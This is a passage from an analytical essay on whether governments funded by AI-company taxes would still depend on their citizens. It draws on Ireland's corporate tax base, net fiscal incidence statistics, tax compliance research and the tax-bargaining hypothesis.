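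The Apple state aid case is the best-known test in Ireland. In 2016 the European Commission found that two Irish tax rulings, from 1991 and 2007, had let Apple assign most of the profits of two Irish subsidiaries to "head offices" that existed only on paper. It ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion plus interest, almost twice the country's annual corporation tax revenue at the time. The Irish government did not want the money and denied giving Apple special treatment. Both Ireland and Apple appealed. They won in 2020, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled against them in September 2024. Apple then paid €12.7 billion in additional corporation tax over four months.

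The Irish government spent eight years trying not to collect such a large sum, which is roughly what the worry about mobile companies predicts. That does not necessarily mean Apple overruled Irish voters. The lower house of parliament backed the appeal by 93 votes to 36, and ministers argued that investors needed to be able to trust Irish tax rulings. If they were right, the public may have gained. Corporation tax receipts have more than quadrupled since 2016, though nobody knows whether the appeal contributed. The clearest lesson is that the body that recovered the money, the Commission, did not depend on Apple's taxes.

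Norway's corporate tax base is about as concentrated as Ireland's, but its government is in a very different bargaining position because the companies can't take their main asset, the oil under the seabed, with them. The Council notes that Norway collects even more tax on profits than Ireland, mostly because of oil. A few producers pay most of this at a marginal rate of 78 percent, compared with Ireland's standard rate of 12.5 percent. They can still hold back new investment, and in 2020 parliament gave them temporary tax relief to keep projects going. Norway also puts its oil revenue into a fund and aims to spend only the expected return, about 3 percent a year.

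Companies that can relocate also need things from the state, including courts, patent protection, skilled workers and, for Ireland's multinationals, access to the EU market. AI also requires a lot of electricity. Data centers used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024, up from 5 percent in 2015, and until late 2025 there was an effective moratorium on new ones in the greater Dublin area. Tech companies were among the country's biggest taxpayers throughout, but they still did not get everything they wanted.

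The US government has some leverage over Ireland's budget. Cronin warns that changes in US tax, trade and industrial policy could strongly affect where these companies locate. Most major drug companies have already made deals with the Trump administration, reportedly promising lower prices and more investment in the United States in return for a three-year delay in tariffs.

### Taxing mobile companies together

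Governments can weaken a company's threat to leave by agreeing on a minimum tax rate. The global minimum tax, which countries negotiated through the OECD, sets a floor of 15 percent for corporate groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million, so moving profits to a tax haven saves them much less. Suppose a group makes €1 billion in profit in a country that taxes it at 12.5 percent, and the rules exempt €100 million of this because the group has staff and buildings there. The top-up tax is 2.5 percent of the remaining €900 million, or €22.5 million. The host country can collect it through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can.

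This protection is weaker for American companies, which include Ireland's three largest taxpayers. In January 2026 the countries in the OECD's tax forum agreed not to charge groups with a US parent top-ups on profits made in other countries. Host countries can still charge these groups a domestic top-up, as Ireland does. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it lets companies average the taxes they pay across high-tax and low-tax countries. A country that wanted to attract American profits could therefore drop its domestic top-up, and other countries could no longer make up the difference.

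For now the minimum tax is bringing Ireland more money. Harris says it will yield €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year over the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). In *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026), the same newspaper links November 2026's record €10.8 billion in corporate tax receipts to the new rate and strong tech earnings. The minimum tax makes Ireland depend more on large multinationals while giving them less to gain by leaving. Their share of revenue could therefore rise even as their leverage falls, which complicates its use as an indicator.

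### Who pays tax on AI profits

So far, much of the taxable profit from AI has gone to companies that supply the hardware. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train and run AI models, reports most of its profit in the United States. TSMC, which manufactures those chips, makes most of its profit in Taiwan. Microsoft sells AI through its cloud business and pays tax in the United States and Ireland. The new disclosures separate tax by country but not by product, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the €5.6 billion Microsoft paid Ireland in the year to June 2026 came from AI. Cronin considers it unclear whether the big tech companies' AI investments will be as profitable as the companies hope.

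AI developers owe little profit tax while they lose money, however much they sell. They can usually carry those losses forward to reduce their tax in later, profitable years. Since 2025, US law has also again let profitable companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it, which lowers their tax bills when they invest. Governments could therefore lose wage taxes to automation years before the companies responsible pay much tax on their profits. The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would raise revenue sooner because it applies to sales, including those of companies that lose money.

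## Whether households pay for the state or are supported by it

Automation that reduces a government's tax revenue from wages would also increase its spending on people who have lost their wages. Net fiscal incidence captures both changes by comparing the cash and services a household receives from the state with all the taxes it bears. Statisticians call a household a net recipient if it receives more than it pays, and a net contributor if it pays more than it receives.

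Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) works this out in five stages. It starts with original income, meaning wages, private pensions and investment income. Adding cash benefits gives gross income. Subtracting direct taxes, such as income tax and national insurance, gives disposable income. Subtracting the indirect taxes people pay when they spend, such as value-added tax, gives post-tax income. Adding public services such as health care and schooling, valued at their cost to the state, gives final income.

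Take an invented household that pays 12,000 in taxes and gets 5,000 in cash and 9,000 in services. Then suppose its wages halve.

| | Before | After wages halve |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Cash benefits | +5,000 | +11,000 |
| Direct taxes | −8,000 | −2,500 |
| Indirect taxes | −4,000 | −3,000 |
| Services, at cost | +9,000 | +9,000 |
| Final income | 42,000 | 34,500 |
| Net gain from the state | 2,000 | 14,500 |

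The household is 7,500 worse off, but its net gain from the state has risen by 12,500. A little over half of the rise (6,500) comes from paying less tax and the rest from higher benefits. Cash benefits have risen from 15 to 43 percent of its post-tax income. A count of net recipients would not register this change, because the household was already one. The size of the gain therefore matters at least as much as the number of net recipients.

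### Who comes out ahead

The latest British figures, in ONS's *Effects of taxes and benefits on UK household income* (2025), cover the financial year ending in 2024. In that year, 53.3 percent of people lived in households that received more in benefits than they paid in taxes. The share was 90.1 percent for people in retired households and 45.8 percent for everyone else. The estimates of final income come from a survey of only about 4,200 households, which excludes people who are homeless or live in care homes.

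France has a similar split. *Extended Household Income in 2023* (André, Barrau and Renaud, 2026), a study for the statistics office Insee, puts the share of net recipients at 56 percent. The share was 96 percent in households where the adults' average age was 65 or older, and 43 percent in all others.

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) instead publishes averages by income group. According to its report *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026), Medicaid and a related program for children were worth 48 percent of the poorest fifth's income before transfers and taxes, up from 9 percent in 1979. For the richest two fifths, all means-tested benefits together have generally been worth less than 2 percent. Watson and Kraschel report in *After Pandemic Relief Ended, CBO Shows Federal Taxes Remained Progressive in 2022* that federal taxes took 1.4 percent of income from the poorest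 fifth and 23.2 percent from the richest. They also calculate that the lower 60 percent of households paid 12.8 percent of all federal taxes in 2022, compared with an average of 22.3 percent in the 1980s. The federal government had therefore become much less dependent on most Americans' taxes before AI played any part.

For poorer countries, the main source is the Commitment to Equity project, which the economist Nora Lustig founded at Tulane University. It applies much the same stages to household surveys from dozens of low- and middle-income countries. In a few of them, including Ethiopia and Tanzania, its studies found more people in extreme poverty after taxes and cash transfers than before, because nearly everybody pays consumption taxes and few receive cash benefits. Counting the value of public schooling and health care usually makes the poor net recipients again, but the method values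 a lesson at the teacher's salary even when the teacher is absent. Globally, *Revisiting Global Poverty Reduction* (2023) attributes about 30 percent of the fall in poverty since 1980 to government redistribution, and 20 percent to public services and other public goods alone.

### How the accounting changes the answer

Many households receive about as much from the state as they pay, so a change in accounting convention can turn net contributors into net recipients, or the reverse. The full French text of Insee's study, *Revenus des ménages élargis à l’ensemble de l’économie en 2023*, has enough detail to test this. The figures below are averages in euros, adjusted for household size. The last row is a rough calculation that subtracts about €5,000 from each group's figure.

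| France, 2023 | Managers and self-employed | Clerical and service workers | Manual workers | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income before transfers | 89,000 | 36,700 | 36,300 | 13,400 |
| Income after transfers | 58,200 | 37,700 | 35,800 | 47,400 |
| Net position | −30,800 | +1,000 | −500 | +34,000 |
| Net position without the part funded by borrowing | −32,600 | −100 | −1,600 | +32,500 |
| Net position without police, courts, defense and other collective services | −36,000 | −4,000 | −6,000 | +29,000 |

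In 2023 the French state distributed €66 billion more than it collected through the taxes and transfers in these accounts. A deficit lets more people be net recipients at once, although someone has to service the debt later. Without the borrowed money, the national share of net recipients would fall by only one point, to 55 percent, but the average clerical household would break even instead of gaining slightly.

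Defense is harder to allocate because no one can measure how much of it each person uses. Insee divides it equally among people. Other researchers have divided such spending in proportion to income, on the view that the rich have more to protect. *Government consumption in the DINA framework* (2024) compared both rules with data on who uses public education in the United States and found that only equal division fit well, but this doesn't settle how to divide defense. The ONS and CBO leave defense out of their accounts while still counting taxes that help pay for it, which makes households look more like contributors than they are.

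CBO once allocated most federal spending to households, for 2006, and the results changed a lot when it counted government services. Without those services, working-age households with children paid $17,000 more than they received, according to *CBO Breaks Down the Generational Distribution of the Budget*, a summary by the budget watchdog group CRFB. Including them brought working-age households closer to breaking even and raised the average elderly household's net gain from $14,000 to nearly $20,000.

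How pensions are counted makes the largest difference to the result. Insee treats them as transfers from today's workers, but one can also see them as deferred pay that retired people earned through their contributions. If all the cash benefits that retired French households receive counted as their own income, their net gain would shrink from €34,000 to about €5,000, roughly the value of the collective services Insee credits to them. CBO takes a middle course and counts Social Security and Medicare as income before transfers. Hodge (2024), in *Federal Fiscal System Is Very Progressive*, counted them as benefits and found that the middle fifth of American households gained an average of $15,900 in 2021. The next fifth up gained $1,100, though that was a year of pandemic aid. In 2019 the middle fifth still gained, but the next fifth paid in more than it received.

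All these figures also cover a single year. Most people are net recipients as children, net contributors for much of their working lives and net recipients again in old age. In an earlier study using 2019 data, Insee found that nearly 70 percent of people in their fifties were net contributors and more than 90 percent of those over 65 were net recipients. An aging population therefore raises the national share of net recipients even if no jobs disappear. The share among people below retirement age is a better measure for tracking automation.

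Whether statisticians assign corporation tax to households matters little now, but it could matter a great deal if taxes on AI companies replaced most taxes on wages and spending. The ONS doesn't assign it, so its method could then show almost every British household as a net recipient. Insee assigns companies' undistributed profits, and the taxes on them, to French shareholders. Under its method, net gains and net contributions must balance once borrowing is taken out, so the same change would show a small group of owners paying for everyone else. Insee lacks the data to separate out foreign shareholders, which would be a serious gap in a country like Ireland, where foreign multinationals pay most of the corporation tax.

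### Whether support gives the state a hold over people

In warning about redistributing AI wealth through the state, Kulveit and colleagues claim both that the state would need people's taxes less and that people would need its payments more. Net fiscal incidence adds these two changes together. In the invented household, the 6,500 fall in taxes reflects the first change and the 6,000 rise in benefits reflects the second. Labor-tied revenue is a better measure of the first, so the reason to look at households is to measure the second.

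A government can use what people receive from the state against them. In Venezuela, millions of voters signed petitions for a recall vote against President Hugo Chávez, and the list of names became public. The economists Chang-Tai Hsieh, Edward Miguel and colleagues later matched the list to household surveys. They found that after it came out, signers' earnings fell by about 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points relative to other people's. The government could do this because officials had discretion over jobs and knew who the opponents were. A pension that the law grants to everybody over 67 is much harder to use this way. The government would have to break the law to take it from one critic, or else take it from everyone and risk losing their votes at the next election.

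Cutting benefits has often gone badly for governments. In 2024 the British government limited a winter heating payment to the poorest pensioners. After heavy losses in local elections, it restored the payment to most of the others within a year of announcing the cut. Nine in ten people in retired households are net recipients, and British governments are especially reluctant to upset them. Poor Ethiopians who pay more in tax than they receive in cash benefits have had far less influence over their government.

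The political scientist Paul Pierson explained this pattern in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), a study of the Reagan and Thatcher governments. Large programs create their own defenders, because a cut takes a noticeable sum from people who know what they have lost, while the savings are spread thinly over all taxpayers. When Reagan's administration proposed cutting Social Security benefits for early retirees in 1981, the Senate rejected the idea 96 to 0. Governments that want to cut therefore tend to do it slowly and in ways that are hard to notice. Thatcher's government tied the basic state pension to prices instead of earnings, so pensioners lost little in any one year but a great deal over twenty years.

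Depending on government benefits can even make people more politically active, because they have more to lose. Richer people do more in most kinds of political activity, but Andrea Campbell found in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that older Americans with low incomes were more likely than richer ones to contact officials about Social Security.

Later tests weaken the claim that voters reliably punish cuts. Klaus Armingeon and Nathalie Giger (2008) compared rich democracies from 1980 to 2003 and found no systematic punishment. Governments lost votes mainly when the cuts became a campaign issue. Seonghui Lee and colleagues (2020) pointed out that governments often cut one program and expand another in the same year, which hides the effect. Using legislation in Britain and Denmark, they found that cuts did reduce support for the government and that expansions raised it by about as much,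 so a government can offset the support it loses from a cut by expanding another program. Governments also avoid the cuts they expect to lose them the most votes, so the cuts researchers can study are disproportionately those that looked politically safe.

Not all recipients have as much political influence as pensioners. From 2016 to 2020 Britain froze most working-age benefits in cash terms, while the state pension rose by at least 2.5 percent every year. In the United States, the 2025 budget law made large cuts to Medicaid. The law will leave households toward the bottom with fewer resources and those in the middle and at the top with more, according to CBO's *Distribution of Federal Taxes*. For the poorest fifth of households, Medicaid and the related program for children are worth nearly half as much as their income before transfers and taxes, but these households could not stop the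 law. It left Social Security benefits alone, partly because the budget procedure Congress used does not allow changes to them.

Net fiscal incidence is thus a rough measure of how much a household would lose from a cut in state payments, and very weak evidence of whether it could prevent one. A well-paid couple with a large state pension may be net contributors and still lose a third of their income if the pension stops. The share of post-tax income that comes from state payments, which rose from 15 to 43 percent in the invented household, measures exposure more directly. Judging the power to resist a cut would require knowing how far officials can choose who gets paid, how many recipients vote, and what happened to governments that tried to cut payments.

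It is unclear whether a whole population living on AI revenue would have as much political power as today's pensioners. Recipients would be nearly the entire electorate, but pensioners also draw support from workers who expect to retire and from the belief that they paid for their benefits. Franklin Roosevelt wanted payroll contributions in Social Security because he thought this belief would make it impossible for later politicians to scrap the program. People who had never earned a wage could not say they had paid in this way, though they might claim benefits on other grounds, such as being co-owners of a national fund.

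The larger gap in the evidence is that it doesn't show what would happen if votes counted for less. Pensioners get their way mostly because governments fear losing office, so their success shows that people who depend on the state can have leverage while votes still count. Citizens of oil monarchies live on state support and can't vote their rulers out, but most of them never could, so their case doesn't show what happens when people lose that power. In a democracy, the likelier danger is perhaps that support gradually falls behind the economy. If an AI-driven economy grew by 5 percent a year after inflation and the government raised payments only in line with prices, recipients' income would fall by more than half relative to the economy in fifteen years, without anyone voting for a cut.

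## Willing tax payment as a sign that the state needs cooperation

A government can fund itself through taxes without needing taxpayers' goodwill, since workers can't easily stop paying a tax that their employers withhold. People who have to pay the tax themselves can refuse, which gives the government a reason to keep them willing. Harrington (2021), in *Why Do People Pay Taxes*, therefore treats a gap between the tax people owe and the tax they pay as a problem of legitimacy as well as a budget shortfall.

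The best-known theory of willing payment comes from the political scientist Margaret Levi, whose *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) covers cases from republican Rome to modern Australia. She assumes that rulers want as much revenue as they can get. Forcing everyone to pay is expensive, so rulers do better if most people pay by choice. People will do this if they think the ruler keeps promises and others are paying too. Levi calls this quasi-voluntary compliance, because anyone who doesn't pay still faces punishment if caught. The threat matters even to willing payers, since it assures them that others aren't getting away with paying nothing.

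Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, distinguishes three kinds of taxpayer. Someone who considers the government neither trustworthy nor legitimate pays only under coercion. Someone who trusts it but doubts its legitimacy pays if the government also pursues free-riders. Someone who considers it both trustworthy and legitimate pays without coercion and without checking whether others pay. All three may pay the same amount, so the payment rate doesn't show how many taxpayers are of each kind. Refusal is also ambiguous because, as Levi notes, it can express opposition but can also come from greed, laziness or ignorance.

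### The case for cheating

Economists usually start from a model that Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published in 1972, in which taxpayers have no feelings about the government at all. Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, restates it. Let $t$ be the tax rate, $p$ the probability that the authorities discover hidden income, and $\theta$ the rate they charge on it when they do, including the tax itself. Hiding a dollar saves $t$ if nobody notices and costs an extra $\theta - t$ if somebody does, so the expected gain is

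$$(1-p)\,t - p\,(\theta - t) = t - p\theta$$

A taxpayer who cares only about money will therefore hide some income whenever $t > p\theta$. Disliking risk makes her hide less, but she will still hide some, because the risk on the first dollar is negligible.

Suppose the tax rate is 30 percent and the rate on discovered income is 60 percent. Cheating then pays on average if the chance of discovery is below one half. Sandmo puts realistic audit rates well below 10 percent. If the chance of discovery is 5 percent, each hidden dollar gains the taxpayer 27 cents on average, so we would expect nearly everybody to cheat.

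Most people don't seem to be. Sandmo offers several explanations. People may overestimate the chance of an audit. Employers in most Western countries report wages directly to the tax authority, so for wages $p$ is close to 1 even if no inspector ever opens the file. And some people would feel bad about cheating, which changes the condition to

$$t > p\theta + \frac{B'(0)}{U'((1-t)W)}$$

Here $B'(0)$ is the discomfort of hiding the first dollar, and $U'$ is how much an extra dollar is worth to someone with income $W$ who has paid her tax in full. Dividing $B'(0)$ by $U'$ expresses that discomfort in dollars. Levi's theory can be read as explaining what makes this last term large or small. When a government breaks its promises, for example, cheating feels less wrong, so the term shrinks.

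The government has to keep people's respect if conscience keeps them honest, but not if employers' reports do, so the two explanations have very different implications for citizens' leverage. According to Feld and Frey's *Trust Breeds Trust*, Graetz and Wilde drew the same distinction in 1985, concluding from American audit data that only civic commitment or a lack of opportunity to evade could explain why compliance was so high.

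### Unwilling or unable

An experiment in Denmark came close to settling which of the two matters more there. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

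Employers, banks and other third parties had reported about 95 percent of all income, and only around 0.3 percent of that was missing from tax returns. Taxpayers had hidden roughly 40 percent of the income that no third party reported. Earlier audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of this income, but had no effect on third-party-reported income, which was already almost fully declared.

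The experiment suggests that tax compliance in Denmark is high because most Danes have no opportunity to cheat, so it may not reflect their reputed trust in government. It doesn't show that they would all cheat if they could. People with a lot of self-reported income, such as the self-employed, still declared more than half of it, though they may differ from everyone else.

Third-party reporting also needs cooperation, though more from companies than from taxpayers. An employer and a worker could agree to report a low wage and split the tax they save. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez argued in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (2016) that such deals rarely work in a large firm, because any one of many employees could expose them. A firm that replaced most of its staff with AI would have fewer people who could expose a deal, although its software might leave better records.

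### What surveys and tax gaps pick up

Surveys try to measure tax morale directly. The World Values Survey asks people to rate cheating on taxes from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Afrobarometer, which polls across Africa, has asked whether not paying income tax one owes is not wrong at all, wrong but understandable, or wrong and punishable. *Taxation and accountability in developing countries* (Tsai, Toral and colleagues, 2018) warns that people tend to give the respectable answer, and that some groups probably do so more than others. Afrobarometer's question is less prone to this bias because it doesn't ask about the respondent's own behavior.

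A list experiment offers more protection because respondents never have to admit that they accept tax evasion. Half of them see a list of acts and say how many they consider wrong, but not which ones. The other half do the same with a list that also includes tax evasion. The difference between the two groups' average counts is the share of people who object to evasion.

Even honest answers may reveal little about whether people pay. Tsai and colleagues found hardly any research that checked attitudes against tax records. A Danish employee could consider evasion justified and still pay in full. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Thomas Isbell's Afrobarometer paper *Footing the bill?* (2022) reported that, over the previous decade, Africans had become less likely to see taxation as legitimate and more likely to think that others avoid it. This could reflect lower trust in governments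 or higher taxes. Slemrod's *Trust in Public Finance* found that trusting populations allow larger governments, whose taxes then reduce compliance.

The tax gap, the difference between what people and companies owe in tax and what they pay, has the advantage of measuring money. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimated that Americans paid 85 percent of the tax they owed for 2022 on time. It calls this the voluntary compliance rate, although the figure includes tax that employers withheld. Its audits show a similar pattern to the Danish ones, with misreporting of about 1 percent for wages subject to withholding and 55 percent for income that hardly anyone besides the taxpayer reports. Tax gaps also include honest mistakes and the debts of bankrupt companies.

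The bigger problem for tracking consent is that the gap depends on how much income third parties report. Suppose that Marland, the invented country from earlier, extends third-party reporting over thirty years while its people become much less willing to pay.

| Marland | First year | Thirty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of income that employers and banks report | 80% | 95% |
| Hidden part of that income | 0.3% | 0.3% |
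| Share of income that only taxpayers report | 20% | 5% |
| Hidden part of that income | 30% | 60% |
| Hidden part of all income | 6.2% | 3.3% |

Evasion has doubled wherever Marlanders can still evade, yet the overall figure has almost halved. The finance ministry would report great progress.

### Do people pay more to governments they approve of?

Levi's theory predicts that people will hold back money from a government that turns out to be dishonest. Brazil's federal government made it possible to test this when it audited randomly chosen municipalities and published the results. Timmons and Garfias (2015), in *Revealed Corruption, Taxation, and Fiscal Accountability*, found that municipal property tax revenue rose after clean reports and fell as the reports revealed more corruption. The effects were short-lived, and Timmons and Garfias describe the constraint on local governments as modest.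 An earlier version, *Government performance, taxation and citizen participation* (2011), found that revealing good or bad performance on many measures other than corruption made no difference to revenue.

Because municipalities were chosen for audit at random, the evidence is unusually strong. But the outcome is a town's revenue, which also depends on how hard the town tries to collect. Castaño Bonilla (2023) found that revenue rose by about 10 percent after audits and attributed the increase to investment in the capacity to tax. A mayor caught stealing might also hesitate to pursue unpaid taxes. Either would change revenue without changing people's willingness to pay.

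*Participation, Legitimacy and Fiscal Capacity in Weak States* (Grieco, Kamara and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem because it follows individual property owners in Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone. The city was carrying out a tax reform that raised assessed bills fivefold and tripled revenue in its first year, according to the International Growth Centre's *Can participatory budgeting build government legitimacy and tax revenues in weak states?* The researchers invited a random half of 3,618 owners to join WhatsApp groups with their neighbors. The groups discussed what their area needed, raised those needs with local politicians and voted on a project worth about $1,500, which the city delivered six months later. The owners who weren't invited got the same services, so any difference between the two halves came from taking part.

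Participants came to think better of the city government on all nine of the study's measures, including whether it listened to them and how well it ran services, but on average they were no more likely to pay their property tax. Supporters of the mayor's party became 7.4 percentage points more likely to pay, from a base of about 23 percent, while everyone else became 4 points less likely.

The second group's results don't fit Levi's argument well, because its members also thought better of the city government but paid less. Grieco and colleagues suggest that the discussions taught people where the parties stood on the tax reform, which the mayor supported and her opponents resisted, and that people then followed their party. Legitimacy may still matter over a longer period. A city that tracked only its payment rate would have missed both the gain in approval and the partisan split.

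The result also casts doubt on a more hopeful finding from Brazil. Touchton, Wampler and Peixoto (2019), in *Of Governance and Revenue*, found that municipalities with participatory institutions collect significantly more tax than similar ones without them. But those municipalities chose to adopt the institutions, and may have differed in other ways that helped them collect tax.

Tsai and colleagues review experiments with letters to taxpayers, and the results are similarly mixed. In Guatemala, payments rose when people learned that 65 percent of their fellow citizens had already paid, as Levi would expect. In Peru, information about other people's compliance worked no better than a plain reminder. In Argentina, messages about public services and other taxpayers had no effect, but threats of enforcement did. Across developing countries, Tsai and colleagues consider the evidence strongest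 for the effects of public services and punishment, and weaker for those of social norms and legitimacy.

### When software checks every return

AI could make self-reported income harder to hide, as employers' reports did for wages. In the numerical example above, a government has to detect at least half of all hidden income to make cheating unprofitable. Human auditors could never examine that many returns. Software can compare every return with bank records, invoices and property registers, and it can also find taxable property that no register lists. By 2022, French tax officials had used image recognition on aerial photographs to find more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools in nine départements, worth about €10 million in tax.

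People may dislike the use of AI in government even when it works. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed about 1,200 people in Britain descriptions of officials or AI systems handling taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. When the description stressed the benefits of AI, trust in government rose from 3.2 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale, but the feeling of losing control over government also rose, by about 0.4 points. When the description added that the state could become unable to manage without AI, trust fell below its level under human officials, and the share of people who felt a loss of control rose from 45 to 82 percent. These were reactions to hypothetical cases, and opinions may change with experience. If people did come to resent these systems, their resentment wouldn't show up in tax receipts, because the same systems would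 make refusing to pay very difficult.

A high payment rate is therefore good evidence of cooperation with the government only where people could get away with not paying. More useful measures would be the evasion rate on income that nobody else reports, which requires random audits like the Danish ones to estimate, and the share of revenue that comes from such income. If that share falls toward zero, the government no longer needs taxpayers' goodwill to collect revenue, however honest they are.

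### Organized refusal

Knowing who hasn't paid doesn't guarantee that a government can make them pay. Sandmo points out that the basic deterrence model treats discovery as if it were conviction. Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain introduced the poll tax, a flat charge on almost every adult, in 1989 and 1990. Local councils had registers and knew who owed them money, but millions of people withheld it anyway, and the courts struggled to process the cases. Thatcher lost office in November 1990, and the following March her successor's government announced that it would abolish the tax. Refusal was only part of the reason, as there had also been a serious riot and Conservative members of parliament feared for their seats.

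In Ireland, fewer than half of the households that received the first water bills in 2015 paid them. After the 2016 election, the new government suspended the charges, and it later refunded the people who had paid. Refusal has also worked for people without the vote. In 1928, peasants in Bardoli, in British India, refused to pay a 22 percent increase in land tax. The authorities seized land and livestock, but an official inquiry then cut the increase to about 6 percent.

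Other tax refusals failed. In 1906, after the tsar dissolved Russia's first elected parliament, many of its members called on the population to stop paying taxes and supplying recruits. Few responded, and the signatories went to prison. The state collected little of its revenue through direct taxes in any case. In 1989, residents of the Palestinian town of Beit Sahour refused to pay taxes to the Israeli authorities. The army sealed off the town for weeks and confiscated goods, and the occupation continued.

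These cases can't be used to calculate a reliable success rate, because histories tend to leave out refusals that died out. In these five, people won when they opposed a particular charge and lost when they challenged who governed them. The winners were also all refusing bills they had to pay themselves. Most wage earners have not had that option since the 1940s, when the United States and Britain began withholding income tax from ordinary pay. Governments can also respond to a refusal by changing the tax. In 1991 the British government cut every poll tax bill by £140 and covered the cost by raising value-added tax, which people pay as part of the price in shops, from 15 to 17.5 percent.

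## Whether being taxed makes people hold governments to account

Successful tax refusals lowered or eliminated people's tax bills. The tax-bargaining hypothesis goes further, claiming that governments that need to tax people end up giving them a lasting say. It assumes that a ruler needs revenue and has no easier source than the population, and that the people with money can withhold it or move it out of reach. They ask for something in return for paying, and the ruler agrees because willing payers cost less than coerced ones. If AI companies came to fund the state, the ruler would no longer need the population's money, and the first assumption would fail. How much that would matter depends on how well the rest of the argument holds today.

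### Payers who can leave

*A note on taxation, development, and representative government* (Bates and Lien, 1985) gave the hypothesis its standard economic form. In its model, a government that wants revenue may defer to taxpayers' policy preferences to make them more willing to pay. Taxpayers with more mobile assets can get a better bargain.

In a hypothetical example, a king taxes landowners and merchants at 10 percent. Each group owns property worth 1,000, so each pays him 100. Both oppose a war that is worth 30 to him. If he fought it, the landowners couldn't move their fields and would still pay 100, but the merchants would move 40 percent of their goods to a foreign port, which would cost him 40 in taxes. He therefore calls off the war. The landowners get what they want only because they agree with the merchants. If the merchants favored the war, he would fight it and the landowners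 would pay for it.

Bates and Lien's model follows the same logic as Clark and colleagues', and that logic is not especially democratic. Bates and Lien present their model as an account of how particular parts of the private sector gain control over policy, and of the limits of democracy as well as its origins. In a modern economy, multinationals are in the position of the model's merchants, while a nurse with a mortgage is closer to a landowner. Under the model, she has little leverage as a taxpayer unless she can emigrate or work off the books.

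### Kings who could compel

Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues that representation began as a duty imposed by strong kings and became a right later. The bargaining account assumes that kings were weak and had to make concessions to get cooperation, but England, its main example, was the most centralized state in Europe before it had a parliament. Nobles who held land from the king had to attend his court, and from the eleventh century staying away marked them as rebels. In the thirteenth century the king also ordered towns and counties to send representatives with full power to bind their communities to whatever Parliament decided. The communities had to cover the cost, which for a knight could be double his daily wage for military service.

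On this account, Parliament became effective because the king could tax the nobility. Nobles who paid heavily had both a reason and the means to organize against him. In France and Castile the nobility was largely exempt, so the group best able to restrain the ruler had little interest in preserving an assembly. French communities bargained hard over taxes, but representation never became the way the whole country was governed.

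Boucoyannis reports in *Medieval Institutions*, a summary of her later book, that English kings extracted two to three times as much as French kings did before Parliament emerged. The crown had confiscated the land of at least 44 percent of the 317 English nobles in one dataset. Taxes were also too irregular to sustain an institution. Meetings about tax made up at most a third of all meetings of the English Parliament and the French Estates-General before 1350. The English Parliament met regularly because it was also a court, and people always had disputes to settle.

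This is a strong objection to the idea that parliaments came from rulers' weakness, but a weaker one to the idea that taxes lead people to make demands. Boucoyannis expects such demands to follow taxation that a state already enforces, and she accepts that bargaining may matter more once representative institutions exist. Rich democracies have long had such institutions, so the medieval evidence can't settle whether taxes help keep their governments responsive.

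### Taxes compared with services

In *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test two versions of the hypothesis that taxation leads people to demand a say in government. In the first, people dislike taxes and demand a say when taxes take a larger share of the economy. In the second, they care about what they get for their money and demand a say when taxes rise relative to the government services they receive. Ross found no support for the first version, but he did find that countries tended to become more democratic after taxes rose relative to services.

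The invented household whose wages halved went from paying 86 cents in tax for each dollar it received from the state to paying about 28 cents. If automation did this to millions of households, then by Ross's argument they would put less pressure on the government, even though they still paid some tax and the country had no oil.

But a government that raises taxes while cutting services is often in a crisis, and the crisis itself may bring down the regime. Most large increases in democracy in those years were also in countries that began as autocracies. Ross's result is therefore weak evidence that low taxes relative to services would make an established democracy less democratic.

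Dom, Morrissey and Tagem (2023), in *Taxation and accountability in sub-Saharan Africa*, used data on up to 47 African countries from 1980 to 2019. Countries that collected more tax as a share of GDP scored higher on V-Dem's measure of vertical accountability, which covers the quality of elections and party competition. The correlation was strongest for income taxes. They found no such correlation for measures of accountability through courts or civil society.

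Democracies may simply be better at collecting taxes, so Dom and colleagues also looked at changes in revenue caused by shocks to exchange rates and to export and import prices. The effect on accountability remained. This method assumes that the shocks affect politics only through taxes, which is doubtful because a collapse in export prices also makes people poorer, and that alone can turn them against a government. The timing also fits the argument poorly, since average government revenue in the region fell from about 14 percent of GDP in the early 1980s to 11 percent in the mid-1990s, yet many of these countries introduced multiparty elections in the early 1990s.

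### A tax campaign in Kananga

Experiments can avoid much of this because researchers control who gets taxed. The most important one took place in Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. When the country divided its provinces in 2015, the provincial government in Kananga lost a diamond-rich territory and, according to its finance minister, 40 percent of its revenue. Much as the hypothesis would predict, the governor then turned to a property tax that the government had never tried to enforce on ordinary homes.

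Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied the campaign in 356 neighborhoods. The government had randomly chosen which of them to tax in 2016 and which to leave until later. In the first group, collectors went door to door, wrote a taxpayer number on each house and asked for payment on the spot. Most owners owed about $2 a year, roughly a household's daily income. In the other neighborhoods, owners were still supposed to pay at the tax ministry, but almost nobody did. Every fifth property in both groups got a flier about the campaign, so Weigel could separate the effect of being taxed from the effect of hearing about it.

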